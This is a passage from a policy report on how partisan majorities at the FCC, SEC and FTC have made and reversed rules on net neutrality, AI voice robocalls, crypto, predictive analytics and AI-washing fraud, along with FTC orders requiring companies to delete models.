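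Jessica Rosenworcel, who had dissented from the repeal, led the commission under President Biden. Because she waited so long for a majority, the FCC did not restore the 2015 rules until April 2024. The delay probably deprived the order of its best chance in court, because the Supreme Court changed the standard of review two months later.

### From dissent to majority

Brendan Carr, who dissented in 2024, became chair the next time his party won the White House, as Pai and Rosenworcel had after their own dissents. So when a new majority repeats arguments from earlier dissents, it is often because the dissenters now have the votes. In his 2015 dissent Pai argued that the statute made broadband an information service and that Title II would discourage investment in networks. Both arguments were central to the repeal he led two years later. He also predicted in the dissent that a court, Congress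 or a future commission would undo the order.

The Democrats' theory dated back to at least 2002, when Michael Copps, a Democratic commissioner, dissented from the FCC's decision to classify cable internet as an information service. When that decision reached the Supreme Court in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), Justice Antonin Scalia also dissented, arguing that cable companies plainly sold a transmission line along with their other services. Wheeler's majority adopted much the same view in 2015. Rosenworcel's 2024 order drew on her objections to the repeal and on the D.C. Circuit's complaint that Pai's commission had neglected public safety.

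In 2017, the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case about the 2015 order, and Judges Janice Rogers Brown and Brett Kavanaugh wrote long dissents. Brown argued that companies that connect people to the internet offer exactly the "capability" in the definition of an information service, and the Sixth Circuit quoted that passage with approval in 2025. Kavanaugh argued that the FCC needed clear authorization from Congress for such a large step. The Sixth Circuit judges who suspended the 2024 order relied on the same principle.

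### Deference and its end

For forty years courts reviewed readings like these under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Judges first asked whether Congress had settled the question in the statute. If the text was ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read it differently. In *Brand X* the Supreme Court called the 1996 definitions ambiguous and accepted the FCC's reading. It added that an agency could change its reading if it gave adequate reasons.

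For net neutrality, this meant that two opposite readings of the statute could both be lawful. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 order and then its repeal, each time without deciding which reading was correct, so the choice was left to whichever party held three seats on the commission.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by 6–3. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it ever since. An agency whose position changes with elections is at a disadvantage, because frequent reversals are evidence that it has no settled view.

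A Sixth Circuit panel suspended the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order on August 1, 2024. The Federalist Society's *The Sixth Circuit Stays the FCC's Latest Net Neutrality Flip-Flop* notes that George W. Bush, Clinton and Biden had each appointed one of the three judges. A different panel, made up entirely of Republican appointees, set the order aside on January 2, 2025. "Applying Loper Bright means we can end the FCC's vacillations," Judge Richard Griffin wrote in the opinion, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025).

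Griffin read the words "offering of a capability" to mean that a company provides an information service if it offers customers the ability to do one of the listed things, such as retrieving a video from Netflix's servers, even if the company does not store or process information itself. Every internet provider offers that ability. The FCC replied that on this reading telephone service would be an information service too, since callers retrieve information from each other. The court answered that "information" in the act means knowledge in some recorded form, such as stored data, while a telephone company only transmits what people say.

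The FCC had a weaker argument from history. In 1998, two years after Congress wrote the definitions, the agency told Congress that internet access was an information service. The FCC's one contrary example from that year was a ruling that classified high-speed telephone lines as telecommunications, but it covered only the line to the home, which then usually came from a different company than the internet access. When Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton voted to suspend the order, he calculated that the information-service classification had been in force for all but three of the previous 28 years.

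A legal theory that won in court before 2024 is no longer safe from challenge. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court left standing its earlier holdings that "specific agency actions" were lawful, and the internet providers argued that *Brand X* therefore decided the case in their favor. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because *Brand X* concerned the FCC's 2002 ruling, not its 2024 order. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) concludes that, for agencies generally, orders that courts upheld under *Chevron* may be safe, but new orders that use the same theories are open to challenge.

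Public interest groups asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case and failed in March 2025. In August they decided not to go to the Supreme Court, Law360 reported. Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* concludes that the fight "appears to be over", which is nearly right. A future Democratic majority could reclassify broadband again and hope for a different court. The Sixth Circuit heard this case because challengers had filed in several circuits and a judicial panel chose among them, and other appeals courts need not follow its reading. But courts would not defer to the FCC's interpretation, and the agency would face a contrary precedent and have to explain its record of reversals. The Supreme Court that decided *Loper Bright* could also review the result.

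The 2017 repeal is thus the only party-line decision on classification still in effect. It passed by the same margin as the 2015 and 2024 orders, and the majority that adopted it lost power in 2021. It remains in effect largely because a court adopted its reading of the statute.

### What outlasted the cycle

Internet providers still have to tell the public how they manage their networks. That duty began in the 2010 order and survived in some form under every later majority, including the one that repealed the other net neutrality rules. Disclosure cost providers little, so few people had a reason to attack it, and a court confirmed in 2014 that the FCC could require it.

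California's law has proved stronger than any of the FCC's bans. The state enacted it in 2018, after the repeal, and it forbids blocking, slowing and paid priority. It also limits providers' ability to exempt favored apps from customers' data caps, a practice the 2015 order had not banned outright. The Justice Department sued the day the governor signed the law and dropped the suit in February 2021, after Biden took office. Trade groups for the providers continued their own case and lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in January 2022. AT&T ended its data-cap exemptions for sponsored content nationwide because it could not offer them in California and saw no practical way to keep them elsewhere.

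California's net neutrality law survived because the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband. Federal appeals courts have held that an agency with no power to regulate an activity also has no power to stop states from regulating it. The commission's Republican majority therefore lost the authority to displace California's rules when it classified broadband as an information service in 2017. The Sixth Circuit later held that the statute itself requires this classification, which makes it harder for any FCC majority to override the states. The same limit applies to the commission's later inquiry into preempting state AI laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still preempt the state laws by statute.

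### A 1991 statute and a cloned voice

The FCC's best-known decision on AI is based on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bans using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in most calls to cellphones and homes unless the recipient has agreed. Congress did not define "artificial". Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

In November 2023 the FCC asked the public how the Telephone Consumer Protection Act should apply to AI, and 26 state attorneys general urged the commission to apply the act to any technology that generates a human voice. On February 2, 2024, all five commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, voted to apply it that way. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) treats a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking,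 and rejects an exception for software presented as equivalent to a live agent. No commenter opposed these conclusions.

Under the ruling, a caller may use an AI voice on the same terms as a recording, which generally means getting consent, identifying who is responsible for the call and, in telemarketing, offering a way to opt out. The commission overstated this when it announced in a press release that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, as the law firm Wiley observed in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

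The commissioners agreed easily because the ruling only applied an existing ban to a new way of doing what the ban covered. The commission did not claim power over a new industry or create a new duty. In 2020, with a Republican majority, it had taken a similar step for software that lets an operator play recorded clips during a call.

In 2015 the FCC had stretched the same act, voting 3–2 to define automatic dialing equipment so broadly that the definition arguably covered every smartphone. The D.C. Circuit set that part aside in 2018, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously adopted a narrow definition. For these two FCC rulings the vote does match the outcome, but the stretched reading explains both the dissents and the defeat in court.

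### The New Hampshire penalties

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The FCC proposed fining him $6 million in May and finalized the fine in September. In August, Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the telephone network, agreed to pay $1 million.

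Neither penalty depended on the AI voice ruling. The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The calls had appeared to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Lingo's settlement concerned its failure to check who was calling before vouching for the number. Kramer told reporters he would not pay the fine. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

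The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the voice ruling works. A 2023 fine is better evidence that the 1991 act can be used against deceptive political calls. The FCC used the act to fine two activists $5,134,000 for recorded calls in 2020, made without AI, that tried to frighten people out of voting by mail.

### A ruling that trial judges may second-guess

The commission's unanimous vote does not bind the courts, and it has carried even less weight with them since 2025. Under the Hobbs Act, opponents of an FCC order have 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Seven federal circuits had concluded that this was the only chance to challenge an order, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025), so trial judges there had to accept the FCC's readings of the 1991 act in every later lawsuit. The 60 days for the AI voice ruling ended in April 2024.

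In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a medical practice sued over unsolicited fax advertisements and won the right to represent other recipients. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the act did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge treated that ruling as binding and ended the group action, leaving the practice with a claim worth about $6,000. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in June 2025. Justice Kavanaugh, who had outlined the same argument in a 2019 concurrence, wrote that the Hobbs Act does not mention later lawsuits. He reasoned that courts presume people who are sued may contest an agency's legal claims, and that Congress had not indicated otherwise. Trial judges must now give the agency's view "appropriate respect" but are not bound by it.

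Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the natural reading of the Hobbs Act allows challenges only within the 60-day window, and she predicted that courts would reach conflicting answers. The majority accepted that they would and considered this normal. In *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm with telecommunications clients, expects some companies to skip the 60-day challenge and wait for a friendlier trial judge.

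A company sued over AI calls can now argue that its software's voice is not "artificial". It would probably lose in the ordinary case, because a voice that no person is producing fits the everyday meaning of the word. The Ninth Circuit also wrote in 2023 that the term includes a humanlike sound originated by AI, but it said so only in passing, in a case about text messages. The question is harder when a live person speaks and software translates the words or changes the accent, because the FCC's main reason for calling the voice artificial no longer clearly applies.

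*McLaughlin* also limits what a hostile majority could do. If a later commission ruled that AI voices were not artificial, a person who received a call with an AI voice could still sue and ask the judge to read the statute as the FCC did in 2024. Under the old doctrine, the commission's reversal would have bound most trial courts. The protection now depends more on the wording of the 1991 statute and less on who sits on the commission.

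Exemptions are a better way for a majority to weaken the ruling. The 1991 act lets the FCC excuse some calls from the consent requirement, and even after *Loper Bright*, judges generally respect discretion that Congress has expressly given to an agency. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked for a waiver that would let political callers use AI or recorded voices in calls to cellphones without consent. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the group argued this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. The group's president, David McIntosh, said political speech should get the same treatment as calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, which the FCC already exempts, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). Anna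 Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, warned of chaos close to the election.

The comparison with delivery notices has a weakness, because a special exemption for political messages would invite a First Amendment objection from everyone it left out. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political callers persuaded the Supreme Court that Congress had violated the First Amendment by exempting calls to collect government-backed debts, since the exemption favored one subject over others. The Court struck out the exemption and left the ban on political robocalls in place.

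Comments on the petition closed on October 19, and an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The 2024 ruling remained in force that autumn. Carr's commission was easing other parts of the robocall rules, but the draft order for its September 30 meeting, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), still counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall. The unanimous ruling has therefore lasted longer than the majority that led it, although Carr, one of the Republicans now in charge, voted for it.

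### The political advertisement proposal

In July 2024, five months after the voice ruling, the same five commissioners voted 3–2, with both Republicans dissenting, to propose a rule on AI in political advertisements. The rule would have required television and radio stations, and cable and satellite companies that sell their own advertising time, to ask buyers whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content. If an advertisement did, they would have had to announce this on air and note it in their public files on political advertising.

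The proposal was milder than the voice ruling in that it would not have banned any advertisement, but it had a weaker basis in statute. No provision mentioned artificial content in advertising, so the majority relied on the FCC's general powers over broadcasters and on laws about sponsorship and political files. Carr argued that the commission lacked the authority and that a rule for broadcasters alone would confuse voters, who would see labels on television but not on the same advertisement online. The Republican chair of the Federal Election Commission, Sean Cooksey, objected that the FCC was intruding on his agency's jurisdiction.

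The Democrats never brought a final rule to a vote. Rosenworcel left in January 2025 and Carr became chair. A proposal has no legal force, so he could leave it alone without repealing it, giving reasons for a change of policy or defending anything in court. By then about twenty states had passed their own laws on AI-generated content in election messages.

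## The SEC from 2021 to 2026: crypto, trading algorithms and false AI claims

Courts settled the fight over net neutrality by choosing one reading of a statute, but they never settled most of the SEC's disputed policies from 2021 to 2024. When Republicans gained a majority at the SEC in January 2025, the Democrats' crypto policy consisted largely of unfinished lawsuits and a staff bulletin, and their policy on AI in finance was a proposal they had not adopted. The new majority abandoned nearly all of this within five months. But it kept suing people for making false claims to investors about AI, as the Democrats had begun doing in 2024.

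### Crypto policy by lawsuit

Companies that sell securities to the public generally have to register the sale with the SEC and disclose their finances. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities have to register too. Whether these duties cover crypto tokens depends mostly on the phrase "investment contract" in the legal definition of a security. The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about plots in Florida orange groves that a company farmed for the buyers. It held that an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

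Gary Gensler, who became chair in April 2021, argued that most tokens met this test and that existing law therefore already covered them. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for tokens. The SEC refused in December 2023, over the dissents of its two Republicans, and kept suing crypto companies. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal.

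| Defendant | SEC sued | Position in January 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple, over sales of its XRP token | December 2020 | Final judgment, appeals pending | Judgment and $125 million penalty stand |
| Binance | June 2023 | Most claims going forward | SEC dismissed the case, May 2025 |
| Coinbase | June 2023 | Most claims going forward | SEC dismissed the case, February 2025 |
| Kraken, over its exchange | November 2023 | Claims going forward | SEC dismissed the case, March 2025 |

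The SEC sued Ripple in the last days of Jay Clayton, a Republican-era chair, so the legal theory did not begin with the Democrats. The theory did reasonably well in the trial courts, though judges disagreed about tokens traded on exchanges. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had broken the law by selling XRP directly to institutions, but not by selling it on exchanges, where buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple. Weeks later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same Manhattan court, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs.

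Hester Peirce dissented throughout. She opposed a $100 million settlement with BlockFi, a crypto lender, in 2022 and a $30 million settlement with Kraken, which shut down its US staking program, in 2023. (Staking means locking up tokens to help run a blockchain in return for a reward.) Her main complaint was that the SEC was punishing companies for not registering when it had given them no workable way to do so. Mark Uyeda joined her in August 2023, when the SEC settled with a media company over its NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. They thought the company's promises resembled those made by sellers of watches or paintings.

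### The dismissals of 2025

After the change of majority, Uyeda became acting chair and Peirce led a new crypto task force. Caroline Crenshaw was the only Democrat left. The SEC dismissed the three exchange cases with prejudice, so a future majority could sue those exchanges only over later conduct.

In the Coinbase case, the SEC told the court that it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and had not based the dismissal on the merits. Its explanation was harsher in April 2026, when it listed seven crypto registration cases among those it considered a "misinterpretation of the federal securities laws" and complained that they had identified no direct harm to investors (SEC, 2026).

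The dismissals also kept an appeals court from setting a precedent on how the *Howey* test applies to tokens resold on an exchange. The Coinbase judge had paused that case in January 2025 to allow an appeal on the question, and the dismissal ended the appeal. A future Democratic majority can cite several favorable opinions by trial judges, but those do not bind other courts.

Ripple fared worse than the exchanges, even though the new majority wanted to help it, because its case had reached a final judgment before the majority changed. The Ripple and Coinbase suits relied on the same phrase in the statute, but in August 2024 Torres had already imposed the $125 million penalty and ordered Ripple not to violate the registration law again. In May 2025 the SEC agreed to accept $50 million, return the rest and ask Torres to lift the order. Crenshaw objected publicly. Torres refused because the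 parties could not undo a court's final judgment by agreement. In August 2025 both sides dropped their appeals, which left the penalty and the order in place.

### A staff bulletin and a veto

In March 2022, SEC accounting staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 (SAB 121) without a commission vote. They told public companies that held crypto for customers to record it on their own balance sheets as an asset and an equal liability. Staff were concerned about stolen tokens and about what customers would recover if the company went bankrupt.

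Banks have to fund part of the assets on their balance sheets with shareholders' money, but they normally keep customers' stocks and bonds off those balance sheets. If a bank with a 5% capital requirement held $10 billion of bitcoin for clients, SAB 121 would add $10 billion to its assets, and the bank would need another $500 million of capital for tokens it did not own. Few banks would offer the service on those terms. Peirce objected to the bulletin's substance and to staff making so large a change without the usual public process.

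In October 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that SAB 121 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Congress could vote to void it. The House passed a resolution to do so 228–182 in May 2024, and the Senate then passed it 60–38, with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, voting in favor. President Biden vetoed it. In July the House voted 228–184 to override the veto, 47 votes short of the required two thirds.

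The veto kept SAB 121 in place for less than eight months. On January 23, 2025, three days after Trump took office, SEC staff rescinded it with another bulletin. Members of both parties had opposed SAB 121, but it ended because new staff could withdraw the bulletin as easily as their predecessors had issued it. The veto's one lasting effect was that the Congressional Review Act's ban on reissuing a similar rule never applied to SAB 121.

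### What Congress has settled

Congress enacted part of that ban in the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025 after large bipartisan votes in both chambers. The act covers stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Approved issuers must back them with cash or safe assets such as short-term Treasury debt. Their stablecoins are not securities, so the SEC cannot require issuers to register them. The act also bars the SEC and bank regulators from requiring banks, credit unions and trust companies to count assets they hold for customers as liabilities, so the SEC cannot revive SAB 121 for those firms. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

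Congress has still not decided the larger questions of which other tokens are securities and how the SEC should divide oversight of the exchanges with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives such as futures. The Clarity Act would have settled both, but all the Senate Democrats and four Republicans defeated it in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Democrats had pressed for stronger protection against conflicts of interest because of the Trump family's crypto businesses, Almazora reported.

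Until Congress acts, the answers depend on who controls the commission. Some of the new policy is also easy to reverse. In May 2025, for example, SEC staff stated that common kinds of staking did not involve securities, which undercut the theory of the Kraken settlement. Crenshaw disagreed, and a Democratic chair's staff could withdraw that statement as quickly as Republican staff withdrew SAB 121.

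### A rule for software that steers investors

The SEC came closest to a rule on AI on July 26, 2023, when it proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use "predictive data analytics" to deal with clients. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), a trade group for funds, noted that the proposal followed an August 2021 request for public comment on the design of trading apps and similar services. According to Powell (2023), *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*, Gensler's examples of prompts included flashing buttons and push notifications. He argued that firms could now tailor such prompts to each customer and make them serve the firm's interests.

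A trading app might earn money from every trade and use software that learns which notifications persuade each customer to trade more. Under the proposal, the firm would first have had to examine and test the software for conflicts of interest, which would have existed whenever the software took any interest of the firm into account. The firm would then have had to determine whether the software put that interest ahead of the customer's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, perhaps by removing trading revenue from the software's objective. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough. The firm would also have needed written policies, an annual review and records of all this.

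The SEC (2023) justified special treatment mainly on the grounds that software could spread a conflict of interest to many investors very quickly. It also doubted that investors could use disclosures when software changes its behavior from one interaction to the next.

Both Republicans voted against issuing the proposal, which passed 3–2. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objected most strongly to the proposal's rejection of disclosure, because US securities law assumes that informed investors can decide for themselves. She also doubted that firms could comply. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex software would need 350 hours of initial work and a firm with simple tools would need 25. Peirce asked how a firm could be sure it had found one conflicted factor among thousands in an algorithm. She pointed out that a firm that could not explain why its model had made a recommendation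 might have to modify the model or stop using it.

Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, focused on the definition of "covered technology", which included any analytical or computational method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment behavior. He thought the definition could cover a desktop calculator or even an abacus. The SEC had acknowledged that a spreadsheet with financial formulas could qualify, though a firm with only simple tools could check them in simpler ways. Uyeda also argued that the proposal largely duplicated Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule on brokers' recommendations, and that the SEC should have limited it to interactions the older rule missed.

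That last objection seems partly right. Existing law already covered a broker who recommended a bad fund to earn a commission, whether a person or a program made the recommendation. It was less clear whether the law covered a notification that recommends no specific investment but still prompts someone to trade. A narrower rule could have covered such notifications, and many critics would have found it harder to oppose.

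Two Republican and two Democratic senators urged the SEC to withdraw its predictive data analytics proposal in a May 2024 letter (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds, Heinrich, Crapo and Warner Direct SEC to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics*). They complained that a firm offering free financial education to attract customers would have a conflict of interest under the proposal, even though its interests and the customers' were aligned. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the proposal unworkable and argued that the SEC lacked the authority for it.

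The argument about authority became stronger in June 2024, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down a separate SEC rule on private funds. That rule relied on section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act, which Congress added after the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC had based the part of its AI proposal that covered advisers on the same section. The judges held that the section concerned retail customers. The AI proposal also covered advisers' institutional clients, so at least that part would have been vulnerable in the Fifth Circuit. The protection of retail investors, Gensler's main concern, had a better chance of surviving.

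Gensler told staff to consider a modified version of the proposal and said he was not considering withdrawing it, according to Mulholland's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*. PLANADVISER, a trade publication for retirement plan advisers, reported that the SEC's agenda set October 2024 as the target for a new proposal. The date was not binding, and the SEC missed it.

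The new majority withdrew the proposal and thirteen others on June 12, 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) commits the agency to publishing a new proposal if it returns to the subject. A formal withdrawal makes it harder for a later majority to finish the rule from the old record than if the proposal had just gone unused, as the FCC's proposal on AI in political advertisements did. In 2023 Peirce had suggested guidance or a roundtable instead of a rule, and the SEC held a roundtable on AI in March 2025.

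The commission had voted 5–0 the same day in July 2023 for another proposal, which limited an exemption that let small advisers register with the SEC if they worked through the internet. The SEC adopted it as a final rule in March 2024. The unanimous vote may not be the reason, because this second proposal was also much smaller. The SEC had created the exemption itself in 2002, and its examiners had found that nearly half of the firms using it did not qualify.

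### False claims about AI

In December 2023 Gensler began using the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the word for false environmental claims. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements in the first two cases, both against investment advisers (SEC, 2024).

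Delphia, a firm in Toronto, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it fed its clients' data into AI to predict which companies were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia did not have that capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found that these claims were false and that the firm had also falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's taxes. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Peirce and Uyeda published no dissent in either case.

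The SEC brought both cases under the Investment Advisers Act, which bans advisers from misleading clients, and under the SEC's marketing rule for advisers, which bans untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. Neither the Act nor the rule depends on a definition of AI, so an adviser that falsely claimed to employ fifty analysts would have broken the same law.

The SEC kept bringing cases over false AI claims after its majority changed. In February 2025 it replaced its crypto enforcement unit with one for cyber and emerging technologies, and listed fraud involving AI among its priorities. In April it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. According to the SEC, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing the work by hand while Saniger raised more than $42 million from investors. The Justice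 Department brought criminal charges the same day. Of the cases under the new majority, Saniger's is the most similar to the 2024 settlements, because Nate was a real company with a real product.

Many of the later cases are about theft in which false claims about AI attracted the victims. In the fall of 2026 the SEC sued two shell companies that had allegedly posed as advisers at established financial firms and drawn more than 300 people into a fake AI crypto-trading platform. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that the SEC put the losses at $12.5 million. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) describes hundreds of small investors losing more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes. A majority of either party would pursue such schemes, so these cases are weak evidence that the SEC will also act against established companies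 that exaggerate what their AI can do.

In October 2026, David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said his staff were looking for two kinds of fraud, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. One was the use of AI to deceive people on social media, and the other was companies' failure to disclose their own use of AI properly.

### Why the fraud cases continued

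Congress banned fraud in the sale of securities in 1933 and 1934 and fraud by investment advisers in 1940, and courts have applied those bans ever since. The SEC must prove that a statement was false or misleading and that it mattered to investors. Some provisions also require proof that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless, while for others carelessness is enough. A judge in the Nate case does not need to decide whether Congress had AI in mind. Shares in a startup are plainly securities, whereas the companies in the crypto cases disputed whether the SEC had any authority over the product.

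The fraud theory also fit the new majority's priorities. Paul Atkins, who became chair in April 2025, wanted enforcement to focus on fraud and direct harm to investors, and Peirce had argued in her 2023 dissent that the SEC could pursue bad actors without an AI rule. Honest companies lose nothing when the SEC punishes false claims, so no industry organized against these cases. Crypto companies, by contrast, spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections.

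Politics probably explains part of the difference, because the law alone does not. Trial judges had largely accepted the SEC's crypto theory, but the agency dropped it anyway. A majority that wants to end an unfinished case can do so even when the legal argument is good. Including a fraud claim did not always prevent dismissal either. The Binance suit alleged that the company's US affiliate had misled investors about its controls against manipulative trading, and the SEC dismissed that claim with the rest of the case in May 2025. That same month, however, it sued another crypto company, Unicoin, for allegedly lying about the real estate behind its tokens.

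These examples cannot show whether the original votes mattered. The AI washing settlements drew no published dissent and had the clearest basis in statute, and either fact could explain why the SEC continued with them. The Ripple judgment is more useful evidence because it survived even though the new majority rejected its underlying theory.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 303 standalone enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and 235 in the following year (SEC, 2026), a fall of 22%. The earlier figure includes the rush of cases that the Democrats filed before the inauguration, so the drop in the new majority's own activity may be smaller. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) interprets the agency's statements as encouraging staff to open more cases within its chosen priorities.

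### The commission in December 2026

Atkins and Uyeda are the SEC's only members. Trump has nominated Steven Levine, a Republican who was Uyeda's deputy chief of staff in early 2025, and Kristin Johnson, a Democrat who served on the CFTC under Biden. The Senate Banking Committee approved both 24–0 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate has to vote before the new Congress meets in January. If it confirms them, Republicans will hold three seats and Democrats one, and the fifth will stay empty.

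The commission has no rule specifically on AI. It has staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal on what companies should disclose, but neither is a commission rule, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). For now, the SEC's AI policy is mostly to apply the fraud laws. Johnson may not object, since at the CFTC she called for heavier penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud.

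## FTC orders on AI from 2021 to 2025

Under both Democratic and Republican majorities, the FTC, like the SEC, has punished companies for false claims about AI. It has also brought cases against companies that built models with wrongly obtained data, and cases over products that harmed people, whether or not the seller had lied. Commissioners agreed on most of these cases and disagreed mainly about those involving harmful products.

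### Deleting a model

In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But the feature was already on for users outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, and they could not turn it off. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets and used them to develop facial recognition software that it sold to businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

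The FTC accused Everalbum of ordinary deception for breaking its promises, but the remedy was unusual. Everalbum had to delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from them without consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A trained model keeps working after its developer deletes the training data, so an order covering only the photos would have let Everalbum keep much of what it gained. The FTC had imposed a similar duty in 2019 on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, but that firm was already bankrupt.

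All five commissioners, three Republicans and two Democrats, voted for the Everalbum settlement. Rohit Chopra, one of the Democrats, called model deletion "an important course correction" (*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2021). In 2019 he had dissented when the commission voted 3–2 for settlements that let Google and Facebook keep technology connected with their alleged privacy violations. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. The FTC generally cannot seek one for a first violation of Section 5, but it can for a first violation of a rule, and the commission had written no rule on such practices. He also noted that Everalbum had been more careful with users in the three states that had laws on biometric data, and he urged Congress not to override state privacy laws.

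The commission finalized the order in May 2021, after the Republican chair had left. The vote was 4–0, with two members from each party (FTC, 2021).

The FTC obtained both a penalty and model deletion from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo in a case under a more specific statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). COPPA and the FTC's rule under it require companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. WW and Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children to say they were over 13, and that hundreds of users later changed their birthdates to show they were younger.

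The commission voted 5–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department, and a federal court approved the settlement in March 2022. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any "affected work product". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that this term covered models and algorithms. It was the first use of model deletion, which lawyers call "algorithmic disgorgement", under the children's privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. In 2023 the FTC obtained the same remedy against Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, for models built from customers' videos.

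### False matches at Rite Aid

The Rite Aid case of December 2023 went further because its main charge did not depend on a broken promise. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, including some that linked customers to people whom Rite Aid had added to its database over incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them in front of friends and family. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities than in mostly White ones.

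The FTC called this unfair. Its allegations fit each part of the unfairness test:

- The injury was real, since employees had humiliated innocent people and had some of them removed from stores.
- Customers could not reasonably avoid it, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.
- Any benefit in preventing theft was hard to credit, because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterward.

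Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The commission's three Democrats approved the settlement 3–0 while both Republican seats were empty, so the vote does not show whether Republicans accepted the legal theory behind the case.

### Operation AI Comply

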